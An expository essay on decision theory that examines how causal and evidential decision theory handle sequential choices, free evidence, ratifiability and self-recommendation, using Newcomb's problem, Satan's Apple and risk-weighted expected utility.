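In this made-up example, the chooser in Newcomb's problem takes one box or both. Before anyone opens the opaque box, a vendor offers her a ticket for $9,000 that pays $10,000 if that box is empty and nothing otherwise. She has known about the offer from the start. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and at first she thinks there is a 50% chance that the box contains the million.

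To evaluate her first choice, she has to work out whether she will buy the ticket. If she has taken both boxes, she will be 99% sure that the opaque one is empty. She will expect to gain (0.99 × $10,000) − $9,000 = $900 from the ticket, so she will follow CDT and buy it. If she has taken only the opaque box, she will be only 1% confident that it is empty. She will expect to lose $8,900 on the ticket, so she will decline it.

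Before she has taken any boxes, though, her credence that the opaque one is empty is 50%, so she expects the ticket to lose her $4,000.

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty | Causal value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, no ticket | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes and the ticket | $992,000 | $2,000 | $497,000 |
| Both boxes, no ticket | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

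She would most like to take both boxes and decline the ticket, but she can now choose only how many boxes to take, and if she takes both she will buy the ticket. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, which is worth $3,000 more. If she could rule out the purchase, perhaps by leaving her money at home, CDT would again recommend taking both. She would even pay up to $1,000 to keep the vendor away and so prevent a purchase that CDT will later recommend.

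Maher's general claim is that CDT may favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows she will use CDT for her later choices. In the example, the agent takes one box to stop herself from later acting on the evidence that taking both would give her. This does not concede the one-boxers' argument, which is that an agent should take one box because doing so is evidence that the million is there.

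The example doesn't need such an accurate predictor. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating people's thoughts, but that present methods could predict well enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. If the predictor is right only 70% of the time, a ticket priced at $6,500 has the same effect. Beforehand, the chooser expects the ticket to lose her $1,500, which is more than the extra $1,000, but after taking both boxes she expects it to gain her $500.

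### Why the two assessments differ

Let B be the later act that the agent will choose if she does A now. The causal formula gives A the value

Causal EU(A) = Cr(K₁) × U(A & B & K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ) × U(A & B & Kₙ)

After doing A, however, she will choose B because it has the highest value of all the acts then available when she calculates

Cr(K₁ | A) × U(A & B & K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ | A) × U(A & B & Kₙ)

Both sums use the same payoffs, but the second uses credences updated on the news that she has done A. In the ticket example, her credence in an empty box is 0.5 in the first sum and 0.99 in the second.

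The first sum covers what would happen if she took both boxes, whatever she is actually going to do. It gives a weight of 50% to the situation in which the million is there and she takes both boxes. In that situation, she would wrongly infer from her choice that the box was almost certainly empty and waste $9,000 on the ticket. After she has taken both boxes, she gives this situation a weight of only 1%, because the predictor is rarely wrong.

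An agent who follows EDT uses the 1% from the beginning. She assigns a value of $11,900 to taking both boxes and buying the ticket, $900 more than to taking both without it, so her earlier and later assessments of the ticket agree. She still takes one box, but only because she would have done so without the vendor.

The conflict within CDT also depends on what the agent believes at the start. If e is her credence that the opaque box is empty, taking both boxes and buying the ticket beats taking one box by

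$1,000 + (e × $10,000) − $9,000 = (e × $10,000) − $8,000

CDT therefore favours taking one box only if e is below 80%. An agent who already knows that she always takes both boxes will be about 99% sure that the box is empty. She can take both, buy the ticket and see nothing wrong with either choice.

An undecided agent will not reach this view by thinking about her own leanings. If she leans towards one box, she becomes less confident that it is empty, and one-boxing looks better still. If she is nearly sure that she will take both, e is above 80% and two-boxing looks better. Both choices are ratifiable, because taking both is worth $7,900 less than taking one on the supposition that she takes one, and $1,900 more on the supposition that she takes both. Harper's rule therefore excludes neither, and at 50% its second stage picks one box. It is uncomfortable that the answer depends so heavily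 on the credence she happened to start with, especially since the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs are the same either way.

### Refusing free evidence

Maher's other application concerns information. It seems obvious that an agent should never refuse free, relevant evidence, since she can always ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that an agent who will get free evidence before she acts can expect to do at least as well as she would by acting without it. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) also cites proofs by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

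Maher's example involves a psychology professor called Finkelstein. In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's simplified version, one coin is in a black box and another is in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. Winning is worth 1 to her, losing −2, and not betting 0, so the bet is attractive only if her credence in heads is above two thirds. Before deciding whether to bet, she may look in the white box without losing any utility.

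First suppose that the professor isn't involved, that the black coin is equally likely to be heads up or tails up, and that the white coin matches it 80% of the time. (These figures and those below are illustrative.) If she doesn't look, the bet is worth −0.5, so she declines it. If she looks, she has a 50% chance of seeing heads. Seeing heads raises her credence that the black coin is heads up to 0.8, and the bet is then worth 0.4, so she takes it. Seeing tails lowers her credence to 0.2, and she declines. Looking is therefore worth 0.2, compared with 0 for not looking.

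Good's theorem generalizes this comparison. Without evidence, the agent must choose the same act for every situation she might be in, but with evidence she can either do that or choose a different act for each thing she might learn. So the best she can expect with the evidence is at least as good as the best she can expect without it.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence, dynamic consistency and a technical condition on the agent's probabilities as the assumptions this reasoning needs. Independence means that looking does not itself change how probable the states are. In the coin example, her possible credences after looking are 0.8 and 0.2, which average to the 0.5 she started with. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that she will later choose as she would now want herself to, given what she will have learned.

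The first assumption fails in the case of Professor Finkelstein, who has predicted whether the agent will look in the white box. Suppose he put the black coin heads up if he predicted she would look and tails up if he predicted she wouldn't, and that he is right 90% of the time. Looking cannot turn the coin over, but it is evidence about which way up the coin is. If she starts out thinking she is equally likely to look or not, her credence in heads is 0.5. Looking would raise it to 0.9 even before she takes into account what is in the white box.

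The white coin still matches the black one 80% of the time, but that is no longer enough to stop her from betting. If she sees heads, her credence that the black coin is heads up will be about 0.97. If she sees tails, it will be about 0.69, which is still above two thirds. She will bet either way. When she evaluates looking with the causal formula, however, she uses her present credence of 0.5:

| | The black coin is heads up | The black coin is tails up | Causal value at 50% |
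|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't look, and doesn't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She looks, and bets whatever she sees | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| She looks, and bets only if she sees heads | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

If she expects to use CDT after looking, she will end up in the second row, so CDT recommends not looking. The white coin is as informative as before, but she expects to give it too little weight because of what she will infer from having looked.

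Suppose instead that she can control her later choice and decide now to bet only if she sees heads. Looking is then worth 0.2, so CDT recommends it. Maher proved that if an agent can control her future choices, CDT never recommends against a cost-free observation. The reason is close to Good's. She can adopt the policy of looking and then doing whatever would have been best without looking. By her present credences, this policy is exactly as good as not looking, so the best policy that involves looking is at least as good as not looking.

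CDT also never recommends refusing free evidence if the act of getting it is not symptomatic, a result that Dziurosz-Serafinowicz credits to Skyrms and Arntzenius. A scientist who reads a thermometer usually learns nothing about the temperature from her choice to read it, so Maher's problem doesn't arise for her.

EDT can recommend refusing free evidence too, but for a different reason. Suppose the chooser in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before deciding how many boxes to take. If she looks, she will then take both, because her choice will give her no further evidence about the contents. A predictor who forecasts her final choice has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. Looking is therefore worth about $11,000 to a follower of EDT, while taking one box without looking is worth $990,000. She refuses to look because looking would be bad news, whereas EDT recommends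 looking in Finkelstein's experiment because there it is good news.

### Does ratifiability restore the value of evidence?

If CDT is wrong about Finkelstein's experiment, it is because it ignores the news that looking brings. The ratifiability test takes that news into account. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz therefore asks what happens if CDT gains a simple extra rule that permits only ratifiable acts. He proves that in a choice between getting free evidence and not getting it, getting it is always ratifiable, so the extra rule never forbids it.

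The proof amounts to applying Good's theorem one step later, on the supposition that the agent looks. She has then already learned whatever looking could tell her. Her credence in heads is 0.9, and the credences she might have after seeing the white coin also average 0.9. Since the act brings no further news, free evidence can't make her expect to do worse. In the example, looking is worth 0.7 on this supposition and not looking is worth 0.

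The proof assumes that the agent foresees what she will choose at the second stage and reasons backwards from it. It also assumes that she trusts her future credences as the product of learning, not of something like memory loss or brainwashing. Her later options must also not be symptomatic acts, so the result covers a bet on a coin but not an observation she makes before choosing in Newcomb's problem.

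Permission to look is also weaker than the conclusion of Good's theorem. Conditional on not looking, the agent's credence in heads is 0.1, and looking would lead her to make a bet worth −1.7. Not looking is therefore also ratifiable, and the extra rule gives her no reason to prefer looking.

Other versions of the requirement go further and forbid looking at the free evidence. Harper's rule keeps both options at its first stage, then ranks not looking higher by 0.5 at its second. Barnett's graded rule gives looking a score of 0.7 and not looking a score of 1.7, so the agent again refuses the evidence. On these figures, neither rule guarantees that looking at free evidence is permissible. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves such versions for future work.

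He also argues that not looking can be unratifiable, in which case the agent is required to look. The claim is correct, but his numerical example doesn't establish it. He supposes that she considers herself equally likely to look or not, that looking would raise her credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.6, and that not looking would leave it at 0.5. These figures are inconsistent, because her present credence must be the average of her credences given the two acts. Not looking would therefore have to lower it to 0.4. At 0.4, with his other assumptions unchanged, looking is worth about −0.03, so not looking is ratifiable.

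He gets the result he wants if the link between looking and the coin is weaker. If looking would raise her credence only to 0.55, not looking would lower it to 0.45. Looking would then be worth 0.025 on the supposition that she doesn't look, so not looking would be unratifiable. The error doesn't affect his main proof, because on the supposition that she looks, it doesn't matter what not looking would have indicated about the coin.

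### Is the fault in the rule or in the lack of control?

Since control over later choices removes the refusal, a causal theorist can say that Maher's agents have a practical problem and not a faulty rule. Schwarz defends a view of this kind in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post about a problem from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed calls the problem *Newcomb Insurance*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, and before learning what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are as follows:

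| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is very reliable, so once the agent has chosen her boxes, CDT tells her to bet that the forecast was right. Knowing this, she takes one box if she thinks the predictor probably forecast one-boxing, and both if she thinks it probably forecast two-boxing. Whatever the forecast was, taking one box and betting that it was right leaves her with $50 less than taking both and betting that it was wrong. Taking both and betting that it was right likewise leaves her with $50 less than taking one and betting that it was wrong. If she were choosing among the four complete plans, CDT would never recommend either of the plans she ends up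 following.

Ahmed uses the problem to challenge the argument that two-boxing is right because anyone who takes only one box would have done better by taking both. He thinks anyone moved by this argument should also object to a sequence of choices that is sure to do worse than another. Schwarz replies that an agent should make the most of what she controls when she chooses. She does not control her later bet, so she should treat it like another person's act. Two people who both confess in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could have brought that about alone. If the agent did control both choices at once, she would face a different decision problem, and CDT might give a different answer.

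Neal doubts that Newcomb Insurance could be set up without a predictor who simulates people's thoughts. He argues that with such a predictor, CDT gives a sensible answer once the agent has dealt with the instability. He also doubts that a chooser's first impression of what the predictor did should determine where her deliberation ends. The same doubt applies to the ticket example, in which a chooser who starts with a credence of 79% ends up taking one box and one who starts with 81% ends up taking two.

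Schwarz's reply seems right about what the agent should do. If she is certain to buy the ticket after taking both boxes, she would be foolish to evaluate taking both as if she were going to decline the ticket. But comparing her later self to another person leaves something unexplained. The partners in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas the agent wants the same money when she buys the ticket as she did before. She also differs from someone who gives away his car keys because he expects to be drunk later, since her later judgment will not be impaired. She will have updated her credences correctly, and she will be following the same rule she follows now.

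Her lack of control explains why she gives up the extra thousand dollars, but her disagreement with her later self about the ticket comes from the causal formula, which evaluates taking both boxes with a credence she will abandon as soon as she has taken them. The same feature produces the recommendation to take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist can't simply drop it.

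*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case that produces a disagreement in the other direction. On Tuesday, a seller will offer two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. On Sunday, the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. At most one box is empty, so the buyer must think at least one of them has a 50% or higher chance of holding $3. On Tuesday, the expected net value of buying that box under CDT is therefore at least $0.50.

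On Monday, however, the buyer treats her Tuesday choice as another uncertain event, so she takes into account that the box she buys has only a 25% chance of holding money. She expects to lose $0.25. If the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, CDT recommends paying, although she could keep all her money by refusing that offer and buying nothing on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that she can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday.

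In this case the earlier assessment includes the evidence and the later one ignores it, the reverse of Maher's examples. In both cases, CDT ignores the evidence an act provides only while the agent is choosing that act. Before and after, it treats her choice as evidence like any other. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who used EDT on Monday would also pay the $0.20 if she expected to use CDT on Tuesday. They conclude that the loss comes from the prospect of buying a box on Tuesday, not from using CDT on Monday.

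Maher's result therefore counts against CDT to some extent, because CDT's earlier and later assessments can conflict even when the agent's values stay the same and she learns without error. It doesn't show that EDT is better, since a follower of EDT who looks into the opaque box will also make a choice that she would earlier have wanted to prevent. It also leaves open whether such a conflict is enough to refute a decision rule.

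The conflict also remains when the chooser can control her later choice. Suppose the chooser in the ticket example commits herself to declining the ticket, then takes both boxes. When the vendor arrives, she will be 99% sure that the opaque box is empty, and she will expect her commitment to cost her $900.

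## When does a decision rule recommend itself?

In Maher's ticket example, a follower of CDT objects in advance to one later use of her own rule. Skyrms had already raised the general question in 1982. An agent faces many decision problems, and the question of which method to use for them "is itself a decision problem", so she can apply a decision rule to it. Skyrms called a whole sequence of problems a world. A rule may recommend adopting a conflicting rule in some worlds and will recommend itself in others.

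### Meacham's definition

Meacham turned this remark into a precise test. He takes a decision problem to consist of an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her. A policy, which he calls a comprehensive strategy, assigns one available act to every decision problem. A perspective is a pair of credences and utilities from which someone might evaluate policies. To test a rule from a given perspective:

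1. Work out what a follower of the rule would do in each decision problem. This gives the policy she would carry out, or several policies if the rule sometimes permits more than one act.
2. Apply the rule's own formula to whole policies, using the credences and utilities of the perspective.
3. Check whether the policies from step 1 are among the best in step 2.

Let EU be the kind of expected utility that the rule maximizes, calculated from a given perspective, and let P be a policy that the rule's followers would carry out. The rule is self-recommending from that perspective if EU(P) ≥ EU(Q) for every policy Q.

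A rule can fail because the steps apply the same formula at different times. In step 1, the agent compares acts when she reaches each problem, using whatever she has learned by then. In step 2, she compares whole policies using the credences she has at the outset.

Meacham thinks it is good for a decision rule to recommend itself from a wide variety of perspectives, but he does not require it to do so from all of them. He considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, keep the same utilities and follow the rule without lapses.

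Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before someone offers her a bet on it. The bet would win her 2 on heads and lose her 3 on tails. By then her credence in heads will be one half, so EDT will tell her to decline, although she now prefers the policy of accepting. The mistake comes from her forgetting, and any rule that works from current credences would be vulnerable to it.

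Changing values cause a similar mismatch. Someone who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings may expect to care only about money later. She would prefer a lifelong policy of promoting happiness to the policy she would carry out by following EDT with her future values. She objects to those values rather than to EDT, which only specifies how to pursue whatever values she has.

Meacham's example of a lapse is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 5, an evening at home 0 and an evening of drinking −20. EDT recommends staying at home. But it ranks the policy of going and staying sober higher, at 5, because the value of a policy is the value of carrying out all of it. She expects to break that policy, so the mismatch doesn't show that EDT gives bad advice to people who follow it.

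These exclusions seem fair because they remove failures caused by something other than the rule. They don't remove Maher's ticket example, which involves none of the three.

### EDT and the transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The chooser can see the contents, so her choice is no longer evidence about them, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes whether or not the million is there.

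The predictor has to forecast how she would respond to what she sees. There are four possible policies:

| What she would do | What the predictor does | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | Puts the million in | $1,000,000 |
| Take both whatever she sees | Leaves the box empty | $1,000 |
| Take one if the million is there, both if it isn't | Could make either forecast come true, and chooses the cheaper one | $1,000 |
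| Take both if the million is there, one if it isn't | Cannot make a correct forecast, so does not let her play | – |

The table assumes that the predictor makes no mistakes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about people with either of the first two policies, then before the chooser looks, EDT ranks the one-box policy far above the other, just as it ranks one-boxing far above two-boxing in the ordinary problem. But a follower of EDT will take both boxes once she has looked, so EDT is not self-recommending for someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes.

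Whether CDT recommends itself in Newcomb's problem depends on when the predictor acts. If the predictor will examine the chooser's policy after she adopts it, adopting the one-box policy can cause the million to be there, so CDT ranks that policy highest and does not recommend itself. If the predictor finished before she was born, CDT ranks two-boxing higher by $1,000. CDT's followers take both boxes, so in this case CDT recommends itself.

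Gibbard and Harper used the transparent case to answer the argument that EDT must be better because its followers leave Newcomb's problem rich. In this version they leave poor. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also argues that EDT's success in the ordinary problem does not vindicate it, because that success does not generalize. Lewis replied more directly to the argument from wealth in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A follower of EDT cannot dismiss the transparent case so easily, since before looking she ranks the one-box policy higher by her own standard of rational choice.

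Many people share that ranking. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of his one-boxing students came to agree that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million is there. This is a reason for having a policy of taking one box, but EDT gives it no weight once the agent can see what the boxes contain.

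EDT can also fail when nobody rewards a policy. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. So she bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. Before the series, EDT valued the policy of always betting on the Yankees at a gain of $7.

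### CDT and Satan's Apple

The corresponding problem for CDT is *Satan's Apple*, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), with figures added by Meacham. Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts one of the halves in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece, then the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, until he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), but if she accepts infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, and leaving is worth −10.

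Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, refusing the first won't keep her in the Garden. If she is going to take only finitely many others, accepting the first won't get her expelled. Either way, accepting it makes her better off by 1/2, so CDT tells her to accept. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she eats the whole apple and loses the Garden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9.

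If she had stopped after n pieces, her total would have been

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

For 100 pieces, this is less than 10⁻³⁰ below 1, so the policy of stopping there is worth almost 10 more than the policy that followers of CDT carry out.

No policy is best, because stopping one piece later is always slightly better. Meacham handles such cases by letting a rule permit any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit, which is 1 here. A margin of a billionth of a unit, for example, permits stopping after 100 pieces, but no small margin permits taking them all. CDT is therefore not self-recommending from Eve's perspective.

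Arntzenius and colleagues also consider an Eve who chooses all her pieces in a single decision. They deny that she must include a piece merely because adding it would improve any selection of the others. That inference is safe for someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, where the best outfit includes the green trousers if they go best with every combination of other clothes. But Eve has no best selection, and applying the inference to every piece would give her a terrible one. She should take some large finite number of pieces. Following CDT is therefore acceptable when Eve decides about the whole apple at once but disastrous when she decides piece by piece.

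The ratifiability test doesn't detect the problem. On the usual assumption that Eve's choices are also no evidence about one another, deciding to accept a piece tells her nothing about what she will do with the rest. Accepting it still looks best after she has decided, so each acceptance is ratifiable, even though together they get her expelled from the Garden. EDT also recommends accepting each piece under that assumption. If she instead takes refusing one piece as a sign that she will refuse others, that is a reason to refuse under EDT but not under CDT.

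A similar problem arises in a finite case from Richter, which Meacham also discusses. The man from Death in Damascus is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from either. Jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, which is five hours away. He chooses his direction one step at a time. As he walks towards a city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns round. He wanders for four hours, hungry and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. By his initial credences, walking straight to either city would give him the same chance of survival without the four hours of wandering.

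### The Binding Principle

Eve could avoid her expulsion by binding herself at the start to take exactly 100 pieces. A plan she could revise would not help, because even after taking a million pieces as planned, she would gain by taking one more, and CDT would recommend it. Arntzenius and colleagues add in a note, credited to the philosopher Jamie Dreier, that the commitment must be extremely robust. If it had an independent chance of failing at each later piece, even one in ten million, she would accept infinitely many with probability 1.

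They conclude that an Eve who can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices is rationally required to take every piece. People in situations like hers, they write, are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece for her. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, so he does best for her by accepting piece 37. The same is true of every other advisor and his piece, so none of them makes a mistake, although together they lose her the Garden.

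Meacham generalizes this defence as the *Binding Principle*: if a rule has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the rule. On his account, agents who can bind themselves have extra options. At every point, for each policy, such an agent has an additional act that takes her directly to the outcome the policy would have led to. Extra willpower would not have the same effect. A strong-willed Eve who planned each step as CDT recommends would still take every piece, and if she carried out a different plan she would not be following CDT.

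With these options, both rules pass the test. A follower of EDT binds herself to taking one box before she sees the contents, and the predictor foresees this and puts in the million. In the baseball case, she binds herself to betting on the Yankees. A follower of CDT binds herself to taking a finite number of pieces of apple, and the man in the desert binds himself to walking to one city.

If every policy is available as a single act at the outset, a rule that maximizes expected utility will choose a policy that it ranks best. One can therefore use the Binding Principle to excuse almost any failure of self-recommendation by such a rule, including the one in Maher's example. Using it this way comes close to abandoning the test.

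The principle that excuses CDT for Eve's expulsion also strengthens the argument from wealth against CDT, which is awkward for causal theorists, including Arntzenius and colleagues. They can no longer use the transparent boxes or the baseball bets to show that followers of EDT sometimes end up poorer, because followers who can bind themselves avoid those losses. But in the ordinary Newcomb problem, being able to bind herself doesn't help a follower of CDT if the predictor made the prediction before she was born. She can't influence the prediction, so she takes both boxes and can expect about $1,000.

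### Is inability to bind a good excuse?

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it to a claim a causal theorist might make about mixed acts, that decision instability doesn't matter if it disappears when the agent can toss a coin. But a man in Damascus with a coin that Death cannot predict faces a different decision problem from a man without one, so good advice to the first doesn't make up for bad advice to the second. Meacham agrees that the ability to randomize is desirable, but so is omniscience, and nobody would excuse a rule's bad advice because an omniscient agent wouldn't need it. Likewise, the fact that Eve would have been safe if she could bind herself does not excuse the advice CDT gives her when she can't.

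The analogy is imperfect, but the difference helps Meacham. A coin gives the man in Damascus a chance of survival that neither of his original acts could give him. Eve gains no new outcome from binding, because she can already eat 100 pieces and refuse the rest using only the acts Satan offers her. Her lack of a binding option is therefore a weaker excuse for CDT than the man's lack of a coin.

Meacham does accept a narrower excuse, that a bad result would not count against any particular rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. To show that this excuse does not apply here, he describes a rule that tells an agent to act as she would initially have wanted to bind herself to act. This rule permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces, and its evidential version tells the chooser to take one box even when both are transparent.

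This shows that a rule can avoid the failures, but when the predictor makes a mistake, a chooser who follows this rule sees an empty box beside $1,000 and has to leave the money there. Meacham acknowledges that his rule has counterintuitive consequences of its own and would send the alcoholic to the bar. His argument supports his claim, which is only that the failures of CDT and EDT are defects to weigh against their advantages, and that either theory might still be the best available.

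A defender of CDT could instead deny that sequences of choices can be criticized at all. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, and that someone who makes each one rationally cannot be faulted. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, likewise argues that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, and uses this to rebut arguments about beliefs and preferences that rely on how rational agents would behave over time. This reply is more serious than the Binding Principle, because there is no moment when Eve can choose "take 100 pieces and stop". But if the reply is right, a bad sequence of rational choices is no objection to a rule even when binding would not have prevented it, so the Binding Principle adds nothing.

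Without that broader view, the Binding Principle excuses too much. Meacham credits Elga with noticing that, as stated, it would excuse a rule that maximizes expected utility for agents who can bind themselves and minimizes it for everyone else. Limiting the principle to rules that depend only on current credences, utilities and options rules out this example, but the principle would still excuse Maximin. An agent who follows Maximin turns down both of Pettigrew's bets on the weather, although taking both was sure to leave her better off. If she could have bound herself at the start, Maximin would have recommended taking both, because that plan has the best worst outcome. Her loss arises only because she cannot bind herself, so anyone who counts it against Maximin cannot use the Binding Principle to excuse CDT for what happens to Eve.

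## Which rules recommend themselves when choices carry no news about the world?

The failures of self-recommendation in Newcomb's problem and Satan's Apple depend on a predictor or on an endless series of offers. Pettigrew asks what happens without either, when the agent will face one decision with finitely many options and nothing she does or plans to do causes or indicates how the world is. EDT and CDT then both reduce to ordinary expected utility, which gives each state the same weight for every option. The rival rules allow for risk aversion, imprecise credences, or no credences at all.

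### Choosing before the problem is known

Suppose an agent has to leave instructions for her stockbroker without knowing which investments will be on offer. She needs a policy for whatever problem might come up, and choosing one is a higher-level decision problem:

- The options are policies, including those that followers of the various decision rules would carry out.
- A state says both which problem she will face and how the world is.
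- The utility of a policy in a state is the utility of whatever option it picks there.

An agent who applies her rule to this choice, as in Meacham's test, needs credences about both the world and which problem she will face.

Ordinary expected utility always passes. Let Cr(D) be her credence that she will face problem D and Cr(w) her credence that the world is w, and suppose that these are independent. If a policy s picks the option s(D) in problem D, its expected utility is

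EU(s) = the sum, over all problems D, of Cr(D) × [the sum, over all worlds w, of Cr(w) × U(s(D), w)]

The term in square brackets is the expected utility of the option that s picks in D. In every problem, a follower of the rule picks an option that maximizes this term. The weights Cr(D) are the same for every policy, so no other policy can have a higher total. A policy that picks a worse option in some problem with positive credence has a lower total, so the rule forbids it.

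Pettigrew and colleagues show that the proof does not require the decision problem to be independent of the state of the world. For example, an offer of cheap insurance might be a sign that the insurer expects no flood. The agent then updates on the offer before she chooses, so Cr(w | D) replaces Cr(w) in the formula, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

In his Oxford lecture, Pettigrew uses a bet that pays £10 if the tennis player Paolini wins her match. The agent doesn't yet know the price. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £10, and values money linearly. If her credence in a win is p, accepting at price t is worth 10p − t. A policy of accepting whenever the price is below £10q is therefore worth

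(1/10) × ∫ (10p − t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10q, = 10pq − 5q²

This equals 5p² − 5(p − q)², which is highest when q = p. If her credence is 1/3, her own policy is worth about £0.56 to her. Letting someone with a credence of 1/2 decide for her would be worth about £0.42, although that person also maximizes expected utility.

The method comes from Good's theorem about free evidence. Pettigrew explains that Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein had already averaged over unknown decisions to compare credences, using expected utility as the rule throughout. Pettigrew instead keeps the credences fixed and compares rules.

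### Rules that allow for risk aversion

Many people have preferences that expected utility cannot accommodate. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953, using a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A is certain, but prefer 2B to 2A. The two options in each pair have the same payoff in the last column, and without that column the pairs are identical, so expected utility must favour the A option in both or the B option in both.

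Pettigrew and colleagues use these preferences to construct a case in which a decision rule fails to recommend itself. Suppose the agent has an 11% chance of getting to choose between Safe, which pays £1m, and Risky, which pays £5m with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't get the choice, she receives £1m anyway. Before she knows whether she will get it, a policy of choosing Safe gives her the prospects of 1A, and a policy of choosing Risky gives her those of 1B, so she prefers the Safe policy. If her rule favours Risky once she has the choice, she will carry out a policy that the same rule forbade beforehand.

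If her rule favours Safe instead, suppose she receives nothing when she doesn't get the choice. The two policies then match 2A and 2B, so she prefers the Risky policy and again objects to her own. If she is indifferent between Safe and Risky, adding £1 to both outcomes of Risky breaks the tie, and such a small bonus is unlikely to reverse her preference for 1A.

The argument assumes that a rule evaluates options only by the probabilities and utilities of their outcomes, so it treats policies and lottery tickets alike. The argument applies to any rule that violates the Independence principle. Under this principle, someone who prefers one option to another should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, if she would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.

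The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a prominent rule of this kind. It adds a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. An option with two possible outcomes has the value

worse outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

With more outcomes, one starts with the utility of the worst and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a fair coin toss for 3 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent would rather have 1 for certain.

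Pettigrew's 2022 blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* shows how this rule can fail. In its example, an agent will face one of two problems. She thinks both problems are equally likely, as are the worlds, and her risk function is r(x) = x².

| | World 1 | World 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, option A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First problem, option B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
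| Second problem, option C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second problem, option D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

She will choose A in the first problem and C in the second. As a policy, this gives her a one-in-four chance each of 3, 4, 6 and 19, which is worth

3 + (3/4)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 2 + (1/4)² × 13 = 4.875

The policy of choosing B and D gives equal chances of 2, 7, 8 and 9, and is worth 5.125 by the same calculation. She would therefore rather carry out a policy that picks the option she considers worse in each problem.

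This happens because the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes. In the second problem alone, the 19 has a weight of 1/4. Averaging the two problems would halve that to 1/8, but among the four outcomes of the policy it gets only 1/16. Under expected utility, the weight of an outcome is its probability, so evaluating the problems together gives the same result as averaging them.

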